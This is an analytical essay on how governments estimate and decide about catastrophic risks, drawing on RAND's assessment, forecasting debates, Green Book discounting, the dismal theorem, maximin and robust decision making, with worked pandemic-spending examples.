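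JASON still wanted analysts to study rare attacks, because such an attack comes at the end of a chain of more common events, and researchers can test smaller claims about those events. Analysts usually divided the chain into intent, capability and opportunity, and JASON proposed adding motive. A grandson deep in debt has a motive to kill his rich grandmother, but he has no intent until he decides to do it. JASON thought motive might be easier to measure than intent, and that measuring it would give officials more time to act.

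JASON also rejected the argument that the urgency of the threat justified relaxing scientific standards. It compared the problem to curing cancer or predicting earthquakes, where progress comes in small steps, and warned against building models before collecting data. This is good advice for a research programme, but JASON admitted that it might not meet immediate operational needs. Officials had to decide what to protect in the meantime.

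Aftergood (2009), in *JASON Cautions on Predicting Terrorist Events*, reports that JASON calculated a chance of about 7% of another attack on the scale of 9/11 anywhere in the world over ten years. The figure assumes that huge attacks lie on the same curve as smaller ones, and JASON explained why nobody could show this to be true. Publishing a weak estimate this way is reasonable because readers see its main assumption alongside it.

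### RAND's storylines

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, codified in the U.S. Code, requires the government's report to include expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. For individual threats, the Act requires estimates only "where reasonably feasible and credible", a condition it does not apply to the total.

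The Department of Homeland Security published RAND's assessment at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline for reporting to Congress. Willis and colleagues give likelihoods for some hazards but chose not to make them the main product. In their summary, they give no total likelihood for the 30 years and conclude only that the overall risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade.

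One of their reasons was the thin evidence on many of the hazards. Willis and colleagues did not think expert elicitation would solve this for very new or poorly understood risks. They would have low confidence in a probability for such a risk from any source "for the foreseeable future".

Willis and colleagues also objected that ranking six such different processes by probability would hide more than it revealed. For example, their rate for supereruptions, 6.7 in 100,000 a year, comes to about 0.7% over a century, while their estimates for nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%. Nuclear war could therefore be much less likely than a supereruption or about 120 times as likely.

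The supereruption figure is a physical rate estimated from dated eruptions, while the nuclear range is a spread of published opinions. The range doesn't show whether most experts are near 1% or near 50%. Willis and colleagues consider the true probability of nuclear war unknowable.

RAND's researchers wrote a "storyline" for each hazard instead of ranking the hazards. Each storyline covers what causes the hazard, what harm would follow, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is, which helps to show where someone could intervene. Their example is a solar storm that damages the power grid. A country could rely less on electricity, though this might cost too much. Engineers could shield equipment or install controls that switch it off after a warning. Power companies could keep spare high-voltage transformers, which take a long time to make, and governments could stockpile food.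 An official can compare these options without knowing whether the storm comes once in 100 years or once in 500, but needs some idea of the frequency to decide how many transformers to buy.

RAND considers four kinds of consequence but gives a numerical scale only for deaths, with four steps from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". The other three (damage to ecosystems, instability in societies and loss of human capabilities) have scales for intensity, geographic extent and duration. Damage to ecosystems, for example, can range from a minor loss of function to complete destruction and last for months or centuries. An event that killed few people but left governments unable to function can therefore count as a catastrophe.

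A chart then places the hazards by the geographic extent of their consequences and the quality of the evidence. It separates cases that a single probability would combine. Supervolcanoes appear twice, once for an eruption's local effects and once for its effects on the global atmosphere. AI also appears twice, as an amplifier of existing risks and as "unaligned" artificial general intelligence, whose goals conflict with ours. Willis and colleagues recommend planning for risks where the evidence is adequate, funding research where it could reduce the uncertainty, and adapting plans to uncertainty that research cannot remove.

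The chart is useful for deciding what kind of work to do next. But Willis and colleagues placed the hazards on it by judgement, so it has the same subjectivity that worried them about probabilities. It also leaves out likelihood, so an official could not learn from it how rarely large asteroids hit Earth.

### Can anyone decide without a number?

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when a choice can't be put off. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after its launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against launching, although they had no large statistical trials to draw on. Their managers still had to choose between launching and waiting.

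Deciding whether to pay for protection against a disaster implies a view of how likely it is. Suppose a programme costs £100 million a year and would halve the annual chance of a disaster that costs £2 trillion, roughly the cost of the British pandemic scenario. On average, the programme saves more than it costs if the annual chance without it is above 1 in 10,000. A minister who rejects it because nobody knows the probability is acting as if the chance were below 1 in 10,000, unless there is another reason, such as a better use for the money.

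Stating a probability also makes it easier to see where people disagree. Two officials might both call a risk "significant" when one means 1% and the other 30%. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 above 10%. Its author preferred a number to a phrase such as "significant risk" because it makes disagreement more productive.

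Stating probabilities as numbers also lets readers find mistakes in reasoning that they could not detect in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "less unlikely". Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines a person who puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyber attack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000, which is already ten times the stated total. Hickman calls the change tenfold, so the one in a thousand is probably a slip.

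Forecasters can also be scored once the answer is known. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites its question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. Newspaper articles in the same weeks made contradictory predictions. This is a single success, chosen by an employee, on a question settled within months, so it supports stating probabilities for warning signs much more than for extinction.

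### One model and two answers ten million times apart

The usefulness of a stated probability depends on how it was produced. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. In one dispute, two sets of researchers estimated the risk that laboratory work on more dangerous influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes control, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

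About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument. A later review, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), finds no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Beard and colleagues informally rated ten methods on four criteria. The table gives their ratings for six of them.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
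|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | low to medium | very low | high | low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | low | low | high | low |
| Fault trees | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Structured expert elicitation | medium to high | medium | low | medium |
| Bayesian networks | medium to high | high | low | medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | high | high | very low | high |

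They recommended much wider use of structured elicitation, especially for AI, where most surveys only collected opinions. But experts may be reluctant to take part. When the researcher David Manheim asked specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, many disputed that it could happen. After he talked them through what such a disease would need to be like, all but one accepted that it was possible. They still refused to be quoted, because they feared for their reputations. An official assessment could help by publishing experts' estimates without their names.

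According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum replied that the methods that give better results are harder to use, so an estimate made with little effort will usually be poor. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this trade-off but argued that researchers could still easily improve. Their original review gives examples, such as explaining the reasoning behind an estimate and saying how uncertain it is. They thought researchers often avoided this because admitting uncertainty makes them look less credible.

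Baum's other addition was that many published figures do not measure the probability of an existential catastrophe at all. That probability has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P1 × P2

P1 is the chance of the initial event, such as a supereruption. P2 is the chance that its harm exceeds the threshold for an existential catastrophe, which Baum, following Beard and colleagues, set at the collapse of civilisation. RAND's supereruption figure, about 0.2% over 30 years, is one of its best-supported numbers, but it estimates only P1, and Congress wanted to know both. If P2 is 1%, the chance of a collapse over those 30 years is 1 in 50,000, and if P2 is 50%, it is 1 in 1,000. An online commentary on *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* adds that we also don't know where the threshold lies, for example how many states would have to fail before civilisation could not recover.

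Baum also doubted that officials always need the probability, because a measure that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He is right, but few measures have no downside, since the money could usually reduce some other risk instead. Beard and colleagues think governments need numbers to make such trade-offs.

### The case against numbers for AI

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction from AI to a sceptic. There are no similar cases to count. Extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, which forecasters have tried, do not show whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory does not help much either. Astronomers can estimate the risk of extinction from asteroids by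 combining data on thousands of small impacts with the physics of dust in the atmosphere, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of technology and government. That leaves personal judgement, and even well-informed people in the forecasting tournament disagreed by a factor of 100 or more.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is little evidence of skill at estimating very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who each answer a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that it gives 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Only one question in 100 has a true probability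 below 1%, and luck on the others outweighs the small difference this makes to the score.

That result depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck on the ordinary ones cancels out. If every question is also about an event with a true chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 questions are enough. Researchers could therefore find out who routinely overestimates rare events, but they could not show that the same people overestimate the chance of extinction from AI, which may be unlike anything on the test. So the lack of comparable cases is a much stronger objection than the difficulty of scoring.

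Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say a government that restricts the open release of AI models because of a 10% estimate must be able to explain where the 10% came from. They would still let officials use forecasts of AI milestones, such as effects on jobs, because those can be checked. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

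One reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that restrictions are "likely to increase x-risk", as the essay also claims. On this view, a policy should also help if the risk turns out to be high. This is a good reply to their policy advice, but it doesn't answer their criticism of the numbers. They answer part of the objection by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others. That principle is familiar for ordinary laws, but it is harder to defend when inaction could also do great harm to people who never agreed to the risk.

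Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, and object only that these particular ones are unreliable and unexplained. Doom Debates' podcast *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) misses this point when it attributes their argument to a basic misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief.

Another reader raised a problem that affects any official figure. The probability of extinction from AI depends on what governments and companies do about the danger, and forecasters rarely say what response they assume. An analyst can state the chance that an asteroid will hit Earth, assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equally clear baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable so that they can sell them.

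Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts, and suspected that even the superforecasters' estimates were too high. But the experts' forecasts of the pace of AI have since been less wrong than the superforecasters'.

### A range with a confidence grade

Beard and colleagues cite a compromise used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC uses one set of terms for probability, such as "likely", and another for confidence, which is based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. For example, the IPCC has called it "very unlikely", defined as a probability of 0–10%, that the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is above 6°C.

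Barrett and colleagues' model of accidental nuclear war, with its median of 0.9% a year and 90% range of 0.02–7%, shows how such an entry might read. If the annual risk stays constant, the entry for the 30 years in the American law would be:

> If warning systems and procedures do not change, the likelihood of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia in the next 30 years is 0.6–89%, with a middle estimate of 24%. Confidence in this estimate is low because the range comes from one model, most of its data on alarms are over 40 years old, and only one alert of the most serious kind is known. Confidence in predictions of whether civilisation would recover is also low.

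This is more useful than "negligible to greater than 80%". The reader knows which war the estimate covers, over what period and under what policy, and can see what new evidence would change it. But the range is no narrower, and a minister might reasonably ask what to do with it.

In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018), Rowe and Beard warn that policymakers and journalists often reduce a range to its midpoint or one of its ends. Others take a wide range to mean that experts know too little for the risk to matter. Rowe and Beard argue that a high upper end is itself a reason to pay attention. Confidence grades can be misread in a similar way. Willis and colleagues stress that low confidence means the present understanding could easily change, not that the probability is low.

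The grade matters most when officials decide whether to fund more research. Suppose two risks each have an estimated probability of about 1% and would do the same harm. A long record supports the estimate for the first, while the second is equally likely to have a true probability of 0.01% or 2%. The expected loss today is about the same for both, so a low grade is no reason to spend less on protection. But a study could show that the second risk is either negligible or about twice as likely as estimated, whereas more research on the first would change its estimate little.

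Rowe and Beard also distinguish three uses of a probability that need different levels of precision. An insurer needs an accurate figure. A minister setting priorities may only need to know which of two risks is more likely. Groups that want to work together may only need an upper or lower limit they can all accept. Stating the intended use of the figures in an assessment would prevent some misuse.

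The compromise works best when there is at least a partial record or a model that others can examine. Estimates of existential catastrophe from AI have neither. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites one prominent researcher who puts the chance at 99% and another who considers it effectively zero. Stating "0–99%, low confidence" would add nothing to an official assessment. A storyline is more useful for such a risk. Officials could still publish a panel's median if they label it as opinion and state what kind of experts were asked and when.

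### What happened after the RAND study

The American law also required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to add a strategy for catastrophes to each of the government's main emergency plans. The strategy must protect the health, safety and general welfare of civilians, and the law called for a national exercise to test it. It is unclear whether officials have written the strategy or held the exercise.

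FEMA's future has been in doubt since soon after the study appeared. In January 2025, President Trump called for the agency to be dissolved in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). A council set up to review the agency reported on 7 May 2026. The Nevada Office of Emergency Management warned in a slide presentation (2026) that states should now expect federal help "only for truly significant events". The slides also listed cuts to FEMA's response force and 118 days of shutdowns at its parent department, which had interrupted training and payments.

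The council wanted its recommendations introduced over two to three years, and the Congressional Research Service noted that many of them would probably need legislation. Members of Congress have also proposed several reforms, including the bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *Fixing Emergency Management for Americans Act of 2025* (2026).

None of these changes was a response to RAND's findings, and they would probably have been the same if the report had stated a probability. Leaving smaller disasters to the states could in principle free FEMA to prepare for catastrophes, and the Nevada slides list emerging threats and continuity of government among the new priorities. But FEMA is losing staff, which will make that preparation harder. By law, the next assessment is due in December 2033.

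## How should government act when the probability is disputed?

Officials who can't agree on the chance of a catastrophe still have to decide whether to fund measures against it. British departments that want significant public money must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013, last updated October 2026), the government's guidance on appraisal. Its core method is cost-benefit analysis. Officials put a money value on as many effects of a proposal as they can, multiply uncertain effects by their probabilities, and compare the total with the cost.

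### Pricing a small cut in a large risk

Suppose a measure would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the British population by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.9%. Britain has about 69 million people, so the catastrophe would kill 6.9 million, and the expected number of lives saved is a thousandth of that, or about 7,000. The measure will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a one in 1,000 chance of saving 6.9 million people.

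British officials usually value a life using the transport department's value of preventing a fatality, which reflects what people would pay for small cuts in their own risk. Coverdale (2026), in *greenbook*, a manual for appraisal software, gives it as £2.153 million in 2024 prices. At that value, 7,000 lives are worth about £15 billion. The manual also gives the health department's figure of £70,000 for a year of life in good health. For someone with 40 such years left, discounted at 1.5% a year, this comes to £2.1 million, so the choice of method makes little difference.

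The probability matters far more.

| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 7,000 | £15 billion |
| 0.01 percentage points | 700 | £1.5 billion |
| 0.001 percentage points | 70 | £150 million |

If the measure costs £1 billion, it returns either £15 or 15p for each pound spent, depending on whose estimate officials believe. A hundredfold disagreement is realistic, since individual forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament differed by at least that much about the risk from AI.

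The measure breaks even when it cuts the chance by about 1 in 15,000. Two advisers who put the cut at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 would both approve it, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement.

These calculations leave out most of the victims because HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) defines social value as value to UK residents. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the measure would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and a British appraisal would count fewer than 1% of them. Beckstead and Ord (2014), in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter in the annual report of the government's chief scientific adviser, call the reduction of existential risk a global public good. Every country benefits regardless of who pays, so each has an incentive to let others pay.

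### The case without distant generations

Many arguments for spending more to reduce existential risk depend on the vast number of people who might live in the future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that governments don't need these arguments, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending. They also think a democracy could not base its policy on an argument that would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

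"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" proposes a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. The paper estimates that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill all roughly 330 million Americans, the package would save 330,000 lives in expectation, at about $1.2 million each. American regulators value a life at more than $10 million, so the package would be worth buying even if it were only an eighth as effective.

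The result is much less secure for smaller catastrophes. If a tenth of Americans would die, the same package costs about $12 million per life saved, which is close to the figure regulators use. Nobody has measured the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, either. The tournament's superforecasters put extinction from any cause at 1% by 2100, or roughly 0.13% a decade, so the package would have to remove about three-quarters of the risk they estimate. The experts' estimate of 6% comes to about 0.8% a decade, and it is easier to believe that the package could remove an eighth of that.

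Another objection is that officials derive the price of a life from small risks to individuals, so it may not apply to a risk to the whole population. At £2.153 million each, the lives of everyone in Britain would be valued at about £150 trillion, roughly 50 years of national output, which no country could pay. But people might pay more to avoid losing their family and country all at once than the price for road deaths suggests. It is therefore hard to say whether officials should raise or lower the price for such risks.

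People who count distant generations object that cost-benefit analysis would lead governments to stop too early, after funding only the cheap measures. Shulman and Thornley replied that those measures would achieve most of the possible reduction in risk. They added that the analysis can include what today's citizens would pay to benefit future people, just as it can include what they would pay to protect endangered species.

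### A discount rate with catastrophe built in

Some benefits of prevention arrive decades later, and officials give later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of r, a pound in t years counts as 1/(1 + r)^t pounds today. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force until that October, built its rate of 3.5% as follows:

r = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1% + (1 × 2%)

Here δ is impatience, L is an allowance for catastrophic risk, g is the growth of consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer.

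L was never a careful estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Freeman and Groom (2026) point out in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, that it mixed existential risk with individual deaths and obsolescence, in unspecified amounts. If L were read literally as a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, the chance over a century would be 63%, far above the superforecasters' 9% by 2100.

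An allowance of this kind makes sense for a road, which is worth little if a disaster leaves nobody to use it, but much less sense for a pandemic programme, which is worth most when the disaster comes. Freeman and Groom recommend a μ of 1.25, which means that if a disaster halves people's consumption, an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to them (2^1.25).

They also lowered expected growth to 1.5% and subtracted 0.5 percentage points because rare disasters make savings more valuable. This gives a rate of 1.875%, which they raised to 2% after comparing it with other evidence, including government bond yields. For ordinary projects, they add a premium of 1%, making the rate 3%, because the benefits tend to be largest when the country is doing well. For "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, they recommend a premium of −0.5%, making the rate 1.5%. All these rates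 fall after 30 years and again after 75.

The table shows what £1 billion of future benefits is worth today under each set of rates.

| Benefits arrive in | Old rates | New standard rates | Proposed social insurance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | £356 million | £412 million | £640 million |
| 75 years | £94 million | £136 million | £409 million |
| 100 years | £51 million | £78 million | £339 million |

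The government cut the headline rate to 3% in the 2026 Budget. According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Under the October guidance, which Coverdale quotes, officials "should not use different discount rates for different types of proposals", so ministers seem to have rejected the special rate for social insurance.

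The same rule ended the separate 1.5% discount rate for health. Freeman and Groom supported that change, but they expected officials to compensate by letting the money value of health grow by about 2% a year. A life saved in 30 years would then count for about 75% as much as a life saved now. Without that adjustment, it would count for 41%, compared with 64% under the old health rate, so a department that forgot the adjustment would undervalue pandemic preparedness.

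Discounting makes little difference for risks in the near future. If a measure's benefits are spread evenly over the next ten years, a 3% discount rate reduces their value by only about 15%, which is small compared with the effect of a hundredfold disagreement about probability.

### The dismal theorem

The factor of 2.4 causes problems in extreme cases. Suppose one possible disaster would halve consumption, a less likely one would cut it to a quarter, and so on. Each further halving makes an extra pound 2.4 times as valuable. If each disaster is a tenth as likely as the last, the worst cases add little to the expected value of a pound saved for the future. But if each is half as likely, each adds about 1.2 times as much as the one before, and the total grows without limit.

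In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a general version, the "dismal theorem". Let a disaster reduce consumption to e^(−x) of its present level, so that an extra pound becomes e^(μx) times as valuable, and let f(x) be the probability density of x. The expected value of a pound saved for the future is then:

∫ e^(μx) f(x) dx

The integral is finite if f(x) is a bell curve. But if f(x) has a fat tail that falls like a power of x, the exponential term eventually grows faster than f(x) falls, and the integral is infinite. This implies that society should give up almost everything today to protect the future.

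Weitzman had a good reason to expect a fat tail. Even if a process follows a bell curve, an analyst has to estimate the curve's width from a limited record, and allowing for uncertainty about that width produces a distribution with a power-law tail. His theorem also assumes that the value of an extra pound rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

He did not take the infinity literally. An analyst can remove it by assuming that consumption never falls below some floor, but the answer then depends on the floor. With μ at 1.25, a floor of 1% of today's consumption limits the value of an extra pound to about 316 times its value today. A floor of 0.01% raises that limit to 100,000 times, and nobody has evidence for choosing between the two floors.

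William Nordhaus, who built one of the leading economic models of climate change, replied that the conditions for the theorem rarely hold. The theorem implies that people would pay any amount to remove even a tiny chance of ruin, yet they accept small risks of death every day to save time or money. He also thought societies could learn and change course. In his model, a climate catastrophe happened only if the climate was very sensitive, damages rose very steeply and societies failed to respond.

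Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from an assumption about preferences. An appraisal that values each life at £2.153 million can't produce it, because the total value of the lives lost can't exceed £150 trillion. His point about changing course is persuasive for warming over a century, but much less so for an engineered pandemic that spreads in weeks. Weitzman's more modest conclusion still holds, since an appraisal can depend mainly on the few worst outcomes, for which there is the least evidence.

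A cap also limits the influence of tiny probabilities. A one in 10 billion chance of saving every British resident is worth about £15,000. If an analyst counts 10 million billion possible future people instead, the same chance is worth a million lives. Anyone who can describe a large enough harm can then justify almost any budget, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging.

A hundred separate dangers of 1 in 100,000 add up to nearly 1 in 1,000, so officials who ignore every risk below some cut-off could overlook a much larger combined risk. Beckstead and Ord accept that even an extremely small existential risk can have an unacceptable expected harm, but they restrict their advice to risks with a "sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility". This filter is sensible, but people will still disagree about which risks are plausible enough.

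### Precaution and maximin

Other rules don't use probabilities. The best known is the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. Few people object to that, but it doesn't help governments decide how much to spend. Under the strong form, nobody may do something potentially dangerous until they show that it is safe.

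The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle is paralysing, because every option carries risks. A case study by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, gives an example. Governments might cool the planet by putting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. This could have catastrophic side effects, and stopping suddenly could make temperatures jump. But doing nothing is also a decision, as Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh note, and unchecked warming could be catastrophic too.

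Sunstein has defended a narrower rule called maximin, under which officials choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he found it reasonable when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it does not require giving up too much.

An invented example shows why the condition about cost is needed. A government is choosing how to prepare for the next ten years, during which at most one severe pandemic will happen. It can buy either drugs and vaccines that work only against influenza, or a broad capacity for testing, protective equipment and rapid vaccine production. The table gives the total loss in billions of pounds, including the cost of the policy.

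| Policy | No pandemic | Influenza | New virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new spending | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Influenza stockpile (£2 billion) | 2 | 702 | 2,002 |
| Broad capacity (£20 billion) | 20 | 820 | 1,420 |

Maximin favours the broad capacity because its worst-case loss is £1,420 billion, compared with at least £2,000 billion for either alternative. That seems reasonable for £20 billion, but maximin would still favour the capacity at any price below £600 billion, even if the chance of a new virus were one in a million. It also ranks the influenza stockpile below doing nothing, because the stockpile adds £2 billion to the worst-case loss, although it would save almost £300 billion in an influenza pandemic.

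### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed another approach at RAND and set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In robust decision making, officials look for a policy that does reasonably well in many possible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. The process has five steps:

1. Officials and the people affected list the possible policies, the main uncertainties and what they want to achieve.
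2. Analysts build a model and run every policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, without saying how likely each future is.
3. They look for the conditions under which each policy does badly.
4. They design new policies to fix those weaknesses and test them in the same way.
5. Decision makers compare the remaining trade-offs, and only then ask how likely the dangerous conditions would have to be to change their choice.

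A common way to judge a policy is by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future. In the pandemic example, the influenza stockpile fails badly against a new virus, and the broad capacity is relatively weak against influenza. Analysts might therefore design a mixed policy for £10 billion, made up of the influenza stockpile and the most useful parts of the broad capacity. Suppose its total losses in the three futures are £10 billion, £710 billion and £1,510 billion. The regrets, again in billions of pounds, are then:

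| Policy | No pandemic | Influenza | New virus | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new spending | 0 | 298 | 580 | 580 |
| Influenza stockpile | 2 | 0 | 582 | 582 |
| Broad capacity | 20 | 118 | 0 | 118 |
| Mixed policy | 10 | 8 | 90 | 90 |

The mixed policy is not the best in any single scenario, but it is always close to the best. If officials agree that the chance of an influenza pandemic in the decade is 10%, the mixed policy has the lowest expected loss for any chance of a new virus between 1.6% and 20%. Advisers whose estimates for the new virus differ tenfold within that range can therefore recommend the same plan.

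The method works only if the analysts include the right futures. If the table's new virus had been as mild as the one in Britain's 2019 assessment, the influenza stockpile would have had the smallest regret, and the analysts would have repeated the planners' mistake despite using a sophisticated method. Sometimes no policy is robust, because every option does badly in at least one future. The method also requires skilled staff and time.

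### Planning for shared consequences

Officials can also plan around the consequences of disasters instead of their causes. They can list what different disasters would do, such as cut off electricity or fill hospitals, and fund the capabilities that would help in the most disasters.

Suppose any of five unrelated events would force a hospital to use its generators, and each has an estimated chance of 0.5% a year. The hospital then has about a 2.5% chance of needing them each year. If one of the five estimates is ten times too high, the true figure is still about 2%. A dispute about any single risk therefore has little effect on the decision.

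The same reasoning applies to some global catastrophes. A nuclear war, a supereruption and a large asteroid impact could each block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce have studied foods that people could produce with little sunlight, including mushrooms and bacteria grown on natural gas. A government that invests in such foods doesn't need to settle which of the three disasters is most likely.

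However, this kind of planning mostly helps people cope after a disaster has begun, while prevention usually has to target a particular cause. Generators and spare hospital beds don't prevent a nuclear war or stop a virus from spreading. British planners working from a list of shared consequences could easily have been as unready to test and trace as they were before Covid-19.

### Paying for information before committing

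When a decision can wait, officials can fund research first. Information has monetary value only if it might change their decision, and the pandemic example shows how to calculate that value.

Suppose advisers are evenly split between a 1% and a 10% chance of a new virus in the decade. Officials who average the two, at 5.5%, would choose the mixed policy. That is still the right choice if the true probability is 10%, but if it is 1%, the influenza stockpile would have been better by £3 billion. The two are equally likely, so settling the dispute completely would be worth £1.5 billion.

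Now suppose officials accept the 5.5% but think the extra capacity in the mixed policy is equally likely to perform as the table assumes or to do nothing against a new virus. Buying it is still better on average, but a trial showing that it doesn't work would save the £8 billion that the mixed policy costs on top of the stockpile. Since there is a 50% chance of that result, the trial is worth up to £4 billion. In this example, testing whether the measures work is worth more than twice as much as settling how likely the disaster is, and it is probably much easier.

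Waiting also has a cost, because a new virus could arrive before the extra capacity is in place. The chance of this is 0.55% a year, and working capacity would then save £500 billion. Allowing for a 50% chance that the capacity doesn't work, each year of delay costs about £1.4 billion on average. A three-year trial would cost more in delay than it could save.

Freeman and Groom recommend similar reasoning for irreversible harms such as extinction. They think officials should handle these with "real options" methods, which value keeping choices open, instead of relying on the discount rate. This is a reason to delay steps that nobody can undo, such as releasing a dangerous technology, but a poor reason to delay protection, because a catastrophe during the delay would remove the choice.

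### When the rules conflict

The rule officials use determines whether the dispute about the new virus matters. The table is based on a fixed 10% chance of an influenza pandemic and the assumption that every measure works as described.

| Rule | New virus at 1% | New virus at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | Influenza stockpile | Mixed policy |
| Smallest largest regret | Mixed policy | Mixed policy |
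| Maximin | Broad capacity | Broad capacity |

Planning for shared consequences would also favour the mixed policy or the broad capacity, because testing and protective equipment help against many diseases. Doing nothing fails under every rule, so the dispute is about whether to spend £2 billion, £10 billion or £20 billion.

Expected loss is the best guide when every probability in the disputed range favours the same policy. When the range favours different policies, the mixed policy is a reasonable choice, since it costs at most £3 billion more on average than the stockpile alone if the low estimate is right and saves £42 billion if the high one is. Maximin would mean spending another £10 billion whatever the evidence, which is hard to defend to a minister who could spend the money on hospitals. The influenza stockpile is part of the mixed policy, so the government could buy it immediately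 and run a short trial of the rest.

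## How should extreme risks be presented to ministers and officials?

An analyst who favours the mixed policy still has to persuade a minister to spend £10 billion on it, and the minister will probably have left the post before anyone knows whether the money was well spent. The health secretary, whose department leads on pandemics, changed three times in 2022. If the annual chance of an influenza pandemic is 3%, a minister who stays for two years has about a 6% chance of facing one, but has to pay for preparations from this year's budget.

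Voters give politicians little credit for preventing disasters. In a 2009 study of American elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. Politicians who want to win the next election therefore have a reason to spend on relief after a disaster rather than on preparing for one.

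People remember warnings that come to nothing. In July 2009 British officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths from swine flu, but the official toll was 457. In her review of that pandemic, which Hallett cites, Deirdre Hine was uneasy that people might read worst-case scenarios as predictions. Hallett accepts that a false alarm can do more harm than good and that it weakens trust in the next warning.

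Extreme risks also cross departmental boundaries. Engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and AI each fall mainly to a different department, and all compete with hospitals and schools for Treasury money. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Managing global catastrophic risks* says that public administrations are often slow to respond to new issues and short of technical expertise and imagination. Hallett found that ministers frequently have no training in civil emergencies, and that before Covid-19 they did not challenge their advisers enough. Such ministers depend heavily on how advisers describe a risk.

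### Four ways to make the case

Advocates of more spending on extreme risks have presented them in at least four ways: as a threat of human extinction, as a test of national resilience, as a set of hazards with shared solutions, and as a matter of national security. No published experiment seems to have compared how ministers or officials respond to the four. Judgements about the appeal of each therefore rest on the documents that present the risks in these ways and on how governments allocate money.

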